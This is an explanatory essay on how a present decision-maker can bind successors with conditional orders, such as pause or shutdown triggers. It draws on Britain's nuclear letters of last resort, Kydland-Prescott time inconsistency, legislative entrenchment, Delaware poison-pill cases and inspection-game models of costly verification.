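# Binding future decision-makers with conditional instructions such as pause or shutdown triggers

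## What is a conditional instruction to a successor, and why would anyone give one?

A conditional instruction is an order given now that a later decision-maker must carry out if a stated condition occurs. Examples include a dam owner's standing order to evacuate the valley when the water passes a painted mark, and AI developers' if-then commitments, which are promises to delay a model that reaches some dangerous level of ability until matching safeguards exist. The condition is called the trigger, and it "fires" when the people responsible judge that the condition has occurred. The successor is whoever then has the power to act, who may be a new office-holder, a subordinate cut off from headquarters, or the same person a year later under different pressures. The order works only if someone observes the event, someone with the authority to certify it does so, and the successor complies.

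### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each of the Vanguard-class submarines that carry the country's Trident nuclear missiles. According to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), the Chief of the Defence Staff and other officers bring drafts, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder is on hand for whatever is left over. Forces News reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe.

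The letters are meant for a break in the chain of command. Only the prime minister can order a launch, though in a crisis the prime minister may nominate deputies who inherit the decision (Gower 2019, *United Kingdom*). Gower is a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for the nuclear command system. If an attack killed the prime minister and the deputies and wrecked the means of sending orders, a submarine at sea would have working missiles but nobody to direct it, and its commander would open the letter.

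Its possible contents are known only from reports, most of which trace back to the historian Peter Hennessy and differ slightly. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, quoted an early version in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007): place yourself under American command, sail to Australia, strike the attacker's capital, or use your own judgement. In 2024 The Independent, also relying on Hennessy, listed the options as retaliation, no retaliation, allied command and the captain's judgement. *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed it holds information on the options but withheld it on grounds of national security.

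The condition is harder to pin down than the order. A patrolling submarine listens but does not transmit, because a transmission could give away its position, so the commander cannot ask whether Britain still exists. Gower, who used only public information, describes a long, complex process with many stages. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* reports that the crew tries several ways to pick up signals from various levels of naval and ministry command, then listens for new editions of *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, and that after a wait rumoured to last a few days the commander goes to the safe. New Atlas' *The long goodbye* (2026) puts the wait at 48 hours but gives no source. The 1983 procedure for the older Polaris submarines was quicker. After an evident nuclear attack, or four hours' silence from all British naval communications,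 the commander was to open a separate letter from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's.

The military historian James Jinks maintains that the radio test is real, although it sounds like folklore, according to HotNews.ro's *BBC își închide cel mai vechi serviciu, după aproape un secol*. This Romanian report relays *The Economist* and adds that the Navy now has other methods as well. On 27 June 2026, the BBC switched off the long-wave signal that submarines could receive because the technology was near the end of its life, according to The Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026). Il Post reports that the new protocols leave the radio out and use satellite signals among other things, but names no source for this. If the test was ever as important as people claim, the switch-off removed one of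 the ways submarines could check whether the country had survived.

### The parts of the instruction

Every conditional instruction has the same parts, although the drafter may leave some of them blank.

| Part | What it settles | In the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (trigger) | Which event brings the order into force | An attack has destroyed the government and no lawful authority can reach the submarine |
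| Observer | Who looks for the event | The commander and crew, by listening |
| Certifier | Whose finding settles that the event has occurred | The commander, after the prescribed checks |
| Action | What the successor must do | Whatever the prime minister wrote |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides anything after the trigger fires | No launch |
| Release condition | What evidence allows the action to end | None publicly known, and none possible for a missile in flight |
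| Power to revoke | Who may cancel or replace the order, and until when | The sitting prime minister, once a new letter can reach the boat |

The observer and the certifier are the same person here, an unusual arrangement that follows from the submarine's isolation. Revocation is delayed because nobody can exchange the letter while a boat is on patrol. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) recounts Tony Blair's irritation that a submarine that had sailed shortly before he took office in 1997 was carrying John Major's orders. According to the same blog, Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 50 days in 2022, when patrols lasted about 130 days, probably never got a letter to sea. An instruction can therefore remain in force for some weeks after voters have removed the leader who gave it.

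Whether the letter is obeyed depends on the crew. British submarines have no permissive action links, the locks that keep a weapon unusable until a higher headquarters sends a code. Gower attributes their absence to the last-resort policy, since a submarine that needed a code from London could not act after London was destroyed. The commander is therefore physically able to launch against the letter's instructions or to withhold fire when ordered to launch. Acton had heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might well use his own judgement even if the letter ordered him to retaliate.

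### Why bind a successor at all?

The standard reason in economics for binding a successor, even one who will know more than the person giving the order and mean equally well, is time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan can be the best one available today and still look wrong to the people who must carry it out tomorrow, even though their aims have not changed.

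Their flood plain example shows how this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that building houses on the plain would gain the owners 10, a flood would do 20 in damage to those houses, and levees would cost the public 15. The best plan is to refuse to build levees, because then nobody builds houses there and nobody loses anything. But if the houses go up anyway, the government will build the levees, because 15 is less than the 20 in damage. The owners foresee this, so they build. They gain 10 and the public pays 15, which leaves society 5 worse off than if people had believed the refusal.

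The general argument has two periods. Write x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each, π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, and S for social welfare, which depends on all four. People's behaviour responds to policy: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that plans in advance sets the sum of those same terms and one more to zero:

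∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour through people's expectations. It drops out of the second-period calculation because the earlier behaviour has already happened. The two policies generally coincide only if expectations of π₂ did not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ did not affect welfare.

This can happen without bad faith or surprise. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households. In a later discussion of taxation, Kydland and Prescott point out that it also holds without any uncertainty. If planners solve the problem again after the first period, the new plan differs from the old one even though nobody has learned anything. New information is therefore a respectable reason for a successor to break an instruction, but a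 recalculation that leaves out the earlier benefits is what the instruction was meant to prevent. In practice, a successor can nearly always present such a recalculation as a response to new information.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, studied a more private version of the problem in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding oneself as making one decision in order to increase the chance of carrying out another later. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will destroy his judgement. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, so the plea that would ordinarily cancel his order triggers it instead.

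In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling examined how people bind themselves in order to influence others. A threat commits its maker to do something if the other side misbehaves, even though the maker would by then rather not do it. A promise does the same if the other side behaves well. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would free his victim if he could count on the victim's silence. The victim would gladly promise it, but once free he would have every reason to go to the police. Schelling's remedy is for the victim to hand over a secret that the kidnapper could use for blackmail. Makers have to act against their own interest when a threat fails or a promise succeeds, and in both cases the other party has to believe beforehand that they will.

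An order to retaliate is a threat of this kind, but the letters are opened only after the threat has failed. Naval Gazing, in a reply to readers, gives the arguments for and against retaliating. Britain built the weapons to deter, which requires a commitment to use them. But by the time anyone opens the letter, deterrence has failed, and more deaths would serve no reasonable goal. The first argument is sound before an attack and the second is sound after one. Secrecy lets a prime minister avoid choosing between them in public. Gower observes that an adversary cannot rule out an order to retaliate, whatever the letter contains, so a prime minister could write "do not retaliate" and still deter. According to Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, the Ministry of Defence keeps no superseded letters, so no archive will show whether prime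 ministers have routinely bluffed. Most people who bind their successors cannot use secrecy this way. The flood-plain government, for example, needs prospective builders to know its policy, because a secret refusal would not deter them.

### Why attach a condition?

Time inconsistency is a reason to restrict the successor. An unconditional order would do that too, but it would require precautions even when the danger never arises. Suppose that a danger has a 10 per cent chance of arising, that taking precautions loses 20 units of value, and that the danger destroys 100 units if nobody takes them (the figures are again only illustrative). An unconditional order to take precautions loses 20 every time. Full discretion loses 10 on average if the successor's incentives have turned against precautions, because the successor never takes them. An order to take precautions if and only if the danger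 arises loses 2 on average. With these figures, even a successor who never takes precautions does better than the unconditional order, which helps to explain why people seldom shut down something useful purely as a precaution.

If p is the probability of the danger, c the loss caused by acting and L the harm that acting prevents, a conditional order reduces expected loss by (1 − p)c compared with an unconditional order and by p(L − c) compared with a successor who never acts. These reductions leave out any loss from checking whether the danger has arisen, which must be subtracted from each.

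Binding a successor this way also requires the drafter to describe the danger in advance. A reader of the blog Naval Gazing objected that the British system works only if the crew already knows whom to strike, whereas a surviving government could name an unexpected attacker. The blog's author replied that only a major nuclear power could destroy Britain so thoroughly that no successor government remained, and that after any smaller attack the submarine would find somebody to ask. That answers the objection for today's arsenals, but it relies on a forecast of who will have how many warheads. A drafter who does not trust such forecasts can choose the option "use your own judgement", which keeps the trigger but does not bind the successor to a particular response.

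### What people can see and what they can prove

Contract theorists such as Oliver Hart call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outside enforcer such as a court. A restaurant owner who works beside a cook every night knows whether the cook is careless, but may have no evidence to show a court. A cook who is promised a bonus for taking care therefore depends on the owner's goodwill to receive it, but could sue for a bonus promised for top marks from the inspector.

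Drafters who want an enforceable trigger tend to replace the fact they care about with a proxy that they can prove. The proxy can then fire when there is no danger (a false trigger) or fail to fire when there is (a missed trigger). When the absence of the BBC radio programme *Today* is taken as a sign that the British state has ended, a transmitter failure could cause a false trigger, and an enemy broadcasting a counterfeit *Today* could cause a missed one. Requiring several independent checks and a long wait reduces the risk of a false trigger but gives a real attacker more time.

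No court will ever review a submarine commander's finding, but the commander still has to convince the crew. A launch needs several officers to work together, and Naval Gazing expects that other crew members would interfere if they had seen neither proper orders nor confirmation that the letter applied. Evidence that convinces only the commander may therefore not be enough to launch a missile.

It is usually harder to prove that an action should end than that it should start. One confirmed case of plague is enough to put a ship in quarantine. To let the passengers off, the port doctor needs grounds for believing that nobody on board is infected, which is difficult to show, so ports long used a fixed number of days instead. Ulysses' crew had the same problem. They were to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but with wax in their ears they could not hear whether the song had stopped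 and had to go by something else. If an instruction has no release condition, the successor must choose between continuing indefinitely and stopping whenever it suits them, and a successor who disliked the action from the start will find it easy to stop.

### Whom the instruction binds

Ulysses could bind himself to the mast only because his crew controlled the ropes. Someone who can still release himself has only made a resolution, which is weaker. Binding another party, as a lender binds a borrower or one state binds another, requires consent or leverage, and the bound party has a strong incentive to dispute whether the trigger condition has been met.

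A later office-holder is a different case. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster backed away from his earlier comparison between constitutions and the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, because the people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others. A successor never agreed to the arrangement, may have won office by opposing it, and commands the staff who would have to enforce it. The letters of last resort avoid this difficulty. They bind a commander but leave the next prime minister free to replace them, and they take effect only when everyone entitled to revoke them is dead or out of reach. In ordinary government and in companies, a successor inherits both the duty to obey an instruction and the power to revoke it.

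## What makes a successor obey an instruction it could set aside?

A successor who can revoke an instruction has reason to follow it only if breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Suppose that the instruction is to stop a profitable activity once it proves dangerous, and that the trigger has fired. Let G be the successor's gain from continuing, B the part of the resulting harm that falls on the successor, P the penalty for breach, and d the probability that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty. A successor who cares only about these sums obeys if

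dP > G − B.

Suppose that continuing in breach of the instruction gives the successor a gain of 10 and causes a harm of 30, of which the successor bears 4 and other people bear 26. Continuing leaves society 20 worse off but the successor 6 better off, so a penalty that is sure to be imposed must exceed 6 to deter the successor. If only 30 per cent of breaches are detected, the penalty must exceed 20, because 0.3 × 20 = 6.

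This condition does not include the total harm. If the total rose from 30 to 300 and the successor's share stayed at 4, a selfish successor would be no more inclined to stop. Large fines also have a limited effect, because nobody can lose more than they have. If the successor has only 15 to lose, more than 40 per cent of breaches must be discovered to deter it, however large the fine is on paper.

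### Penalties that nobody would impose

The penalty depends on an enforcer, who can choose whether to impose it. Suppose that punishing a breach leaves the enforcer 3 worse off, in legal fees and lost goodwill, and recovers nothing because the harm has already happened. If the successor believes the threat, it obeys, and the enforcer never bears that loss. Neither could then do better by changing plans alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But if the successor disobeys, the enforcer does better by not punishing it.

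The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, to rule out such bluffs. It requires every part of a plan to be the best choice for whoever must carry it out, at every point the game could reach, including those the plan is meant to prevent. The enforcer would not punish, and the successor, foreseeing this, continues. A promised reward for stopping fails in the same way if the payer can keep the money once the successor has stopped. One remedy is to let the enforcer keep the fine. Collecting a fine of 7 at a cost of 3 leaves the enforcer 4 better off, which makes the threat credible.

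Putting the instruction in a higher law does not solve the problem, because judges and officials must still choose to apply that law. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, therefore treats the entrenchment of constitutional law and judicial review against opposition as something that itself needs explaining.

### Where binding force comes from

A legal duty adds a penalty for disobeying, and most officials also dislike breaking the law. The duty fails if the successor can repeal it or if nobody with a reason to sue has the right to. The successor may also evade the duty without changing the text. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park. A later majority that wants them back could rename the park a recreational area, redefine "bicycle" to cover only machines built before 1900, order the park police to concentrate on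 litter, or give a tax rebate to anyone fined for cycling. Similarly, a successor facing a trigger could reclassify the event or cut the budget of the office that would report it. Posner and Vermeule reply, correctly, that courts deal with evasion under every kind of law, but a court can do so only if somebody brings a case.

Automatic execution takes the decision away from the successor, so the gain from continuing no longer matters once the trigger has fired. It still matters before then if the successor can switch off the mechanism or change its settings. Gramm-Rudman, the American deficit law of 1985, required the budget office to hold back spending above fixed deficit caps. As Posner and Vermeule point out, a simple majority could raise the caps, and Congress did so several times. But a mechanism that nobody can switch off carries out the order even after a false trigger.

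A drafter can instead give third parties a right to enforce the instruction or to veto its repeal, but they need a court that will uphold that right. The United States once signed a treaty with an Indian tribe under which repeal required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress later passed a statute that violated the treaty. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to strike the statute down because it held that Congress's power to pass it was a political question.

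A penalty is easier to collect if the successor has already deposited the money with an outside trustee. If the successor breaches, the deposit is forfeited and the enforcer doesn't have to sue for payment, although the two sides may still dispute whether the trigger fired. To deter a breach, the deposit has to exceed the successor's net gain from it. It also has to belong to the person who decides, because ministers who break state contracts and managers who break company contracts otherwise pay with money that belongs to taxpayers or shareholders.

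Concern for its reputation can lead a successor to obey without a court, but only if it expects to benefit from that reputation in the future. Suppose a reputation for keeping promises brings the successor income of 1 a year, and it discounts future income at 10 per cent. Losing that reputation permanently means losing income worth 10 today, more than a net gain of 6 from setting the instruction aside. If the successor plans to leave in three years, the loss is only about 2.5. Reputation also works poorly when outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger fired. A promisor may also decide that it would lose less by openly withdrawing a promise than by keeping it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

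Finally, the drafter can choose a default that takes effort to reverse. For example, a licence can lapse when the trigger fires, so that a successor who wants to continue must win a new one and can't continue simply by failing to order a halt. Posner and Vermeule describe the closing of American military bases as a weak device of this kind. Members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local voters, so they handed the task to a body outside Congress. A majority could still repeal the arrangement, but doing so would be politically harder. The device works only while a successor would lose more by reversing the default than they would gain by continuing.

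### When everyone present wants to drop the instruction

Renegotiation can remove even a credible penalty. Suppose that continuing is worth 6 to the successor but does 2 of harm to a creditor and 24 to outsiders, and that the creditor may collect 20 from the successor for a breach. The penalty is large enough to make the successor stop, but the creditor receives no payment if it does. The creditor can do better by waiving the right for, say, 4. The successor then continues, and both end up 2 better off than if it had stopped. They have abandoned the instruction without anybody breaking it, and the outsiders, who had no part in the deal, bear the harm of 24.

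In general, the people who can jointly waive an instruction will want to drop it if their combined net gain from continuing is positive. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4, and raising the penalty from 20 to 200 would change nothing, since the parties would waive it anyway. If the creditor bore 10 of the harm instead of 2, the total would be −4 and no price would suit both sides, so the drafter does better to give the power of waiver to those who would suffer the harm. Spreading that power among many holders also makes a deal harder, because the successor must buy them all out, but it makes a waiver just as hard to get when the trigger is false.

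### Can one legislature bind the next?

A legislature can usually change or repeal earlier laws because, under the traditional Anglo-American rule, one legislature cannot bind its successors. If two statutes conflict irreconcilably, the later one prevails. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that a sovereign legislature has no superior on earth, and that an earlier legislature whose laws could bind it would be its superior. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat.

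Posner and Vermeule argue that American law should discard this rule. They define an entrenching statute as an ordinary law with an added clause on how a later legislature may repeal it. If the clause requires a two-thirds vote to lift the bicycle ban, a simple majority could first repeal the clause and then the ban. The drafter can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the clause as well.

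Their main real example is the U.S. Senate, whose rules require sixty votes to end most debates. The rules also carry over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them by the prescribed procedure. When they wrote, later Senates had obeyed these rules. In 2013 and 2017, however, simple majorities lowered the threshold for nominations by overruling the presiding officer's reading of the rules. The text had been in place for decades, but majorities got around it when they wanted something badly enough, as the compliance condition would predict.

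One argument for entrenchment is that it can make a government's promises more credible. A lender may charge a government less interest if a later government needs a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Posner and Vermeule also point to sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date and so prevent a later Congress from keeping it by doing nothing. They see no principled reason to accept these clauses and forbid entrenching clauses, which prevent a later Congress from ending a law by an ordinary vote. They answer Blackstone's argument from equality by saying that legislatures would also have equal formal authority if every one could bind its successors.

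Opponents of entrenchment appeal to democracy. The legal scholar Julian Eule argued that Congress is the people's agent only until the next election. Catherine Fisk and Erwin Chemerinsky objected that the Senate's entrenched debate rule denied voters the right to rule according to their will. Posner and Vermeule, who defend entrenchment, answer that this reasoning would count against constitutions too. Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) replied to them directly, and other defenders of the rule against entrenchment argued that the original meaning of the Constitution prohibits it.

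The disagreement is partly about how much a formal bar on repeal differs from the many other ways a government can burden its successors. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call the case for policing formal entrenchment while tolerating functional entrenchment "uneasy", and their examples of the functional kind include gerrymandering and the admission of new states. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, writes that insulating law from change lets people rely on it but frustrates majorities. A drafter who needs a binding trigger today cannot count on winning that argument in court. It is safer to leave the power of repeal in place and make successors worse off if they use it.

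### Changing the rule and paying for it

Government contracts attach a financial cost to setting aside an earlier commitment. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the federal insurer of American savings institutions (thrifts) lacked the money to liquidate all the failing ones. Regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over. In return, the buyers could count goodwill, the excess of the purchase price over the fair value of the assets, toward the capital that regulations required them to hold. In 1989 Congress changed the capital rules, and regulators could no longer honour the bargain. In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract.

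The government argued that its regulators had no authority to bargain away Congress's power to amend the law. Justice David Souter replied that they had made no such bargain. According to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, he wrote that a contract that shifts the risk of new legislation "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty." Congress remained free to change the rule, and the buyers were entitled to damages when it did. The government also claimed that a "public and general" law could not be a breach. Souter rejected this too. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with him on the first point but not fully on the second.

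*Winstar* protects people who rely on a government's word, but it is weaker evidence that damages restrain legislators. Congress passed the 1989 law before the Court had ruled that the government would have to pay, so the case cannot show whether knowing this would have stopped Congress. The legislators who voted for the law also did not have to pay the damages themselves. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) assigned payment to the fund that had taken over the affairs of the defunct thrift insurer. Damages also require a contract with the government, which members of the public who would suffer if it ignored a safety trigger usually do not have.

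### Boards that tried to bind later boards

Posner and Vermeule answer Eule by pointing out that a company's directors can sign contracts that outlast them. In two disputes in 1998, however, the courts of Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, had refused to let boards bind their successors more directly. Both disputes concerned poison pills, which are themselves conditional instructions. At Toll Brothers, a builder of luxury homes, if any one person or group bought 15 per cent of the shares, every other shareholder could buy new shares at half price, which would massively dilute the acquirer's stake. The directors could prevent this by redeeming the rights to buy those shares, in effect revoking the instruction. The Delaware courts had accepted pills in 1985 partly because shareholders who disliked a board's refusal to redeem could elect another board.

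In June 1997 the Toll Brothers board closed off that route by providing that, for ten years, only the directors then in office, or successors they approved, could redeem the rights. Lawyers call this a "dead hand" pill. In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (1998), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge refused to dismiss a shareholder's challenge to it. The judge decided only that the claims were legally sufficient and did not issue a final judgment, but the reasoning was broad. Delaware's corporation statute requires unequal voting powers among directors and limits on a board's authority to appear in the company's founding charter (its certificate of incorporation), and the complaint alleged that these did not. The company compared the privileged directors to a special committee. The judge replied that a later board can abolish a committee, whereas no later board could have abolished this arrangement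 before 2007. Shareholders who favoured a takeover might also have had to vote for the directors who opposed it, since only those directors could let it through.

Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, tried a milder version. In August 1998 a rival, Mentor Graphics, offered $12.125 a share, about 50 per cent above the market price, and set out to replace the board. Quickturn's directors responded by barring a newly elected board from redeeming the pill for six months if doing so would help a bidder who had backed its election. They also amended the by-laws to put off any shareholder-requested meeting for at least 90 days. Together, the two measures would delay Mentor by at least nine months.

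The Court of Chancery upheld the by-law and struck down the six-month rule as disproportionate. In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, decided on 31 December 1998, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision against the six-month rule on a more basic ground. The law gives any newly elected board full power to manage the company unless the certificate of incorporation limits it, and Quickturn's certificate contained no limit. The rule was invalid even though it was temporary and removed only one power, because that power concerned the possible sale of the company. Nobody appealed the ruling on the by-law, which delayed the election of a new board but left that board's powers intact.

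Directors cannot amend the charter without the shareholders, so a limit placed there has the consent of the people whom future boards will serve. After Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and its founder, the state legislature opened another route by allowing companies to make such agreements with stockholders. The agreements may include only terms that the charter could lawfully contain, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the challenge had come too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The plaintiff's time to sue had started to run in 2014, when the parties signed the agreement, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court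 Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026). The justices did not decide whether the terms had been valid under the older law. A board now has a better chance of binding its successors by giving an outsider an enforceable right than by simply passing a resolution.

### Does the past have a right to rule the present?

Thomas Jefferson thought the dead have no right to govern the living, and he concluded that laws and constitutions should expire at the end of each generation. James Madison replied in a letter of 1790 that this would cause disorder. As the expiry date approached, rights that depended on the old laws would lose their force, and people who wanted to revive those laws would fight people who wanted to change them.

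Posner and Vermeule add that every government burdens its successors, intentionally or not. To keep bicycles out of a park, a legislature could replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority would then have to pay for paving, and nobody would call that tyranny by the past. They ask why it should be worse to make cycling hard to restore by requiring a two-thirds vote. One difference is that a later majority can always raise money for paving, but no majority, however large, could satisfy a rule that bans repeal outright.

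A more modest instruction avoids much of Jefferson's objection because the successor can still revoke it, though with some difficulty. The National Emergencies Act, for example, provides that no later law overrides it unless that law refers to the Act and declares that it does so. A simple majority can still repeal it, but only deliberately and openly. Such an instruction also records what predecessors feared, and successors who disagree must defend their decision publicly.

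How much freedom this leaves the successor depends on the cost of revoking the instruction. In the earlier example, the successor gains 10 by continuing and bears 4 of a harm of 30. Suppose the true harm may turn out to be different, but the successor will know it and always bears the same share. Continuing benefits society only if the harm is below 10. At a harm of 10, the successor's net gain before any revocation cost is about 8.7, so a fixed and certain cost of that size gives it the right incentive. At a harm of 30, its net gain is 6, so it stops. At a harm of 5, its net gain is about 9.3, so it accepts the cost and continues. A cost below 6 would let it continue at a harm of 30, and a cost above 10 would stop it even if the danger had vanished, which is the rule by the past that Jefferson feared. If the successor bore none of the harm, its net gain would always be 10, and no fixed cost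 could prevent reckless revocations while allowing justified ones.

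## What happens when it is costly to find out whether the condition has occurred?

Whether a successor complies depends partly on the chance of detection, which depends on someone's decision to check. That person has a limited budget for testing the model, opening the books or sending a diver down to the dam, and will usually find nothing wrong. The verification cost is the cost of establishing whether the trigger condition has occurred. It affects both the terms a drafter should write and how the people responsible for checking behave.

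### Which reports to check

Economists usually start from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In its model, a firm has a project whose return is uncertain, and an investor is willing to share the risk. Only the firm sees the return. An audit reveals it to the investor without error but uses up resources. The two sides agree in advance which returns will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

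All unaudited returns must carry the same payment, because the firm would otherwise report whichever return carried the smallest payment. The firm will ask for an audit only if what it pays afterwards, plus the cost of the audit, is less than that fixed sum. Suppose that the fixed sum is 50, an audit costs 5, and the return is equally likely to be 20, 60 or 100. At 60 or 100, the firm pays 50 without an audit. At 20, which happens a third of the time, it cannot pay 50, so it asks for an audit and pays, say, 10 plus the 5 for the audit.

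Townsend proved that, under his assumptions, the best contract with fixed auditing rules requires an audit when the firm's return is below some cut-off and none when it is above. This contract is an ordinary loan in which bankruptcy serves as the audit. A firm that dislikes risk values relief from repayment most when its return is lowest, so spending on audits does the most good then.

The general principle is to check claims that would benefit the person who makes them. A developer that wants to keep training a model has little reason to report a danger that does not exist, so an overseer can usually accept a report that the trigger has fired. The overseer does need to check reports of "all clear", but these are the most common. If the danger arises in one year out of ten, an honest developer reports "all clear" in the other nine, so checking all of those reports takes nearly as much work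 as checking every report.

Checking at random reduces the cost of audits. In Townsend's example with two possible returns, the investor audits every low report, and a firm caught lying loses everything. Lying is then much worse for the firm than honesty, so the investor can skip a few audits at random without making lying attractive, and both sides can share the saving. Townsend called this result "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme" to which he had devoted most of the paper. If the punishment were severe enough, audits could be extremely rare. Gary Becker had recommended severe punishment and infrequent monitoring in 1968, but his argument assumes that somebody can enforce very severe punishments, as Ahmadzadeh (2024) points out in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*.

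Random checks also require someone to carry them out. Townsend assumes that the parties use a randomizing device, such as an urn, to decide when to audit, with probabilities known to both. That assumption doesn't cover an inspector who decides each morning whether to audit.

### The inspection game

Suppose an operator can comply with an instruction or secretly evade it, and an inspector can choose whether to check. Checking always catches evasion in time to prevent the harm, but it lowers the inspector's payoff by c. Undetected evasion lowers that payoff by L. The operator gains g by evading undetected and loses P if caught. Each cell of the table lists the inspector's payoff first.

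| | Operator complies | Operator evades |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −c, 0 | −c, −P |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −L, g |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the operator is stable. If the inspector always checks, the operator complies, and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, the operator evades, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

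Let x be the probability of evasion and y the probability of a check. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the expected harm from not checking:

c = xL, so x = c/L.

The operator is indifferent when the expected gain from evading equals the expected loss:

(1 − y)g = yP, so y = g/(g + P).

With c = 1, L = 50, g = 10 and P = 40, the operator evades 2 per cent of the time and the inspector checks 20 per cent of the time. The inspector's expected loss is 1 whether or not it checks, because a check costs 1 and not checking carries a 2 per cent chance of losing 50.

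If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, checking falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but evasion stays at 2 per cent. The inspector relies on the larger penalty and checks less, which cancels the extra deterrence. Evasion falls only if checks become cheaper or the inspector has more to lose. Halving the cost of a check halves evasion to 1 per cent. A legislator who assumes that the inspector will keep checking at the same rate will overestimate the effect of a heavier fine. The political scientist George Tsebelis called this error the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it means treating an opponent who adapts as a fixed risk such as the weather.

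Real checks can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspections that catch a violator only with some probability. If that probability is one half in the example above, the operator evades 4 per cent of the time and the inspector must check 40 per cent of the time. If checks catch fewer than one evasion in five, the operator does better by evading even when the inspector checks every day.

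The result about penalties depends on players calculating exactly and continuing to randomise. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) instead simulates populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates all but one kind of behaviour on each side. Crime was likely to die out when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they were intermediate. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and crime spread to the whole population if it began below the level that made inspection worthwhile. These results are relevant to motorists and taxpayers, who are numerous and learn from one another. A regulator that deals with a handful of well-advised companies is closer to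 the original game.

### Binding the inspector

Now suppose that the inspector can commit in advance to checking 21 per cent of the time. Evading then gives the operator an expected payoff of 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5, so it complies. The inspector loses 0.21 on average instead of 1, and checking just over 20 per cent of the time would reduce that loss to about 0.2. A larger penalty now helps as well. If P is 90, checking just over 10 per cent of the time is enough, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 0.1.

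Because the operator now always complies, every check costs 1 and finds nothing. An inspector who reconsiders will therefore want to skip the next one, as the government on the flood plain wanted to build levees once the houses were up. The check had its benefit earlier, when expecting it led the operator to comply. So a drafter who binds a successor's response to a trigger must also bind the monitoring rather than leave it to the successor's discretion, for example with a protected budget and a random draw that outsiders can verify.

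Game theorists call it inspector leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). The idea goes back to work on arms control in the 1960s. Melvin Dresher analysed an inspector with only a few visits to spread over many periods, and Michael Maschler extended the analysis to an inspector who could commit to a strategy.

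*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's model of an inspector with a limited number of inspections. In the simplest case, the inspector can make one visit in two months and comes in the first month with probability p. The operator can see whether the visit has taken place, and gains 1 from one undetected violation but loses 1 if caught. Violating in the first month gives the operator an average payoff of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Waiting gives an average of p, because the operator can safely violate in the second month only if the inspector has already visited. The inspector's best choice is p = 1/3, where the two payoffs are equal.

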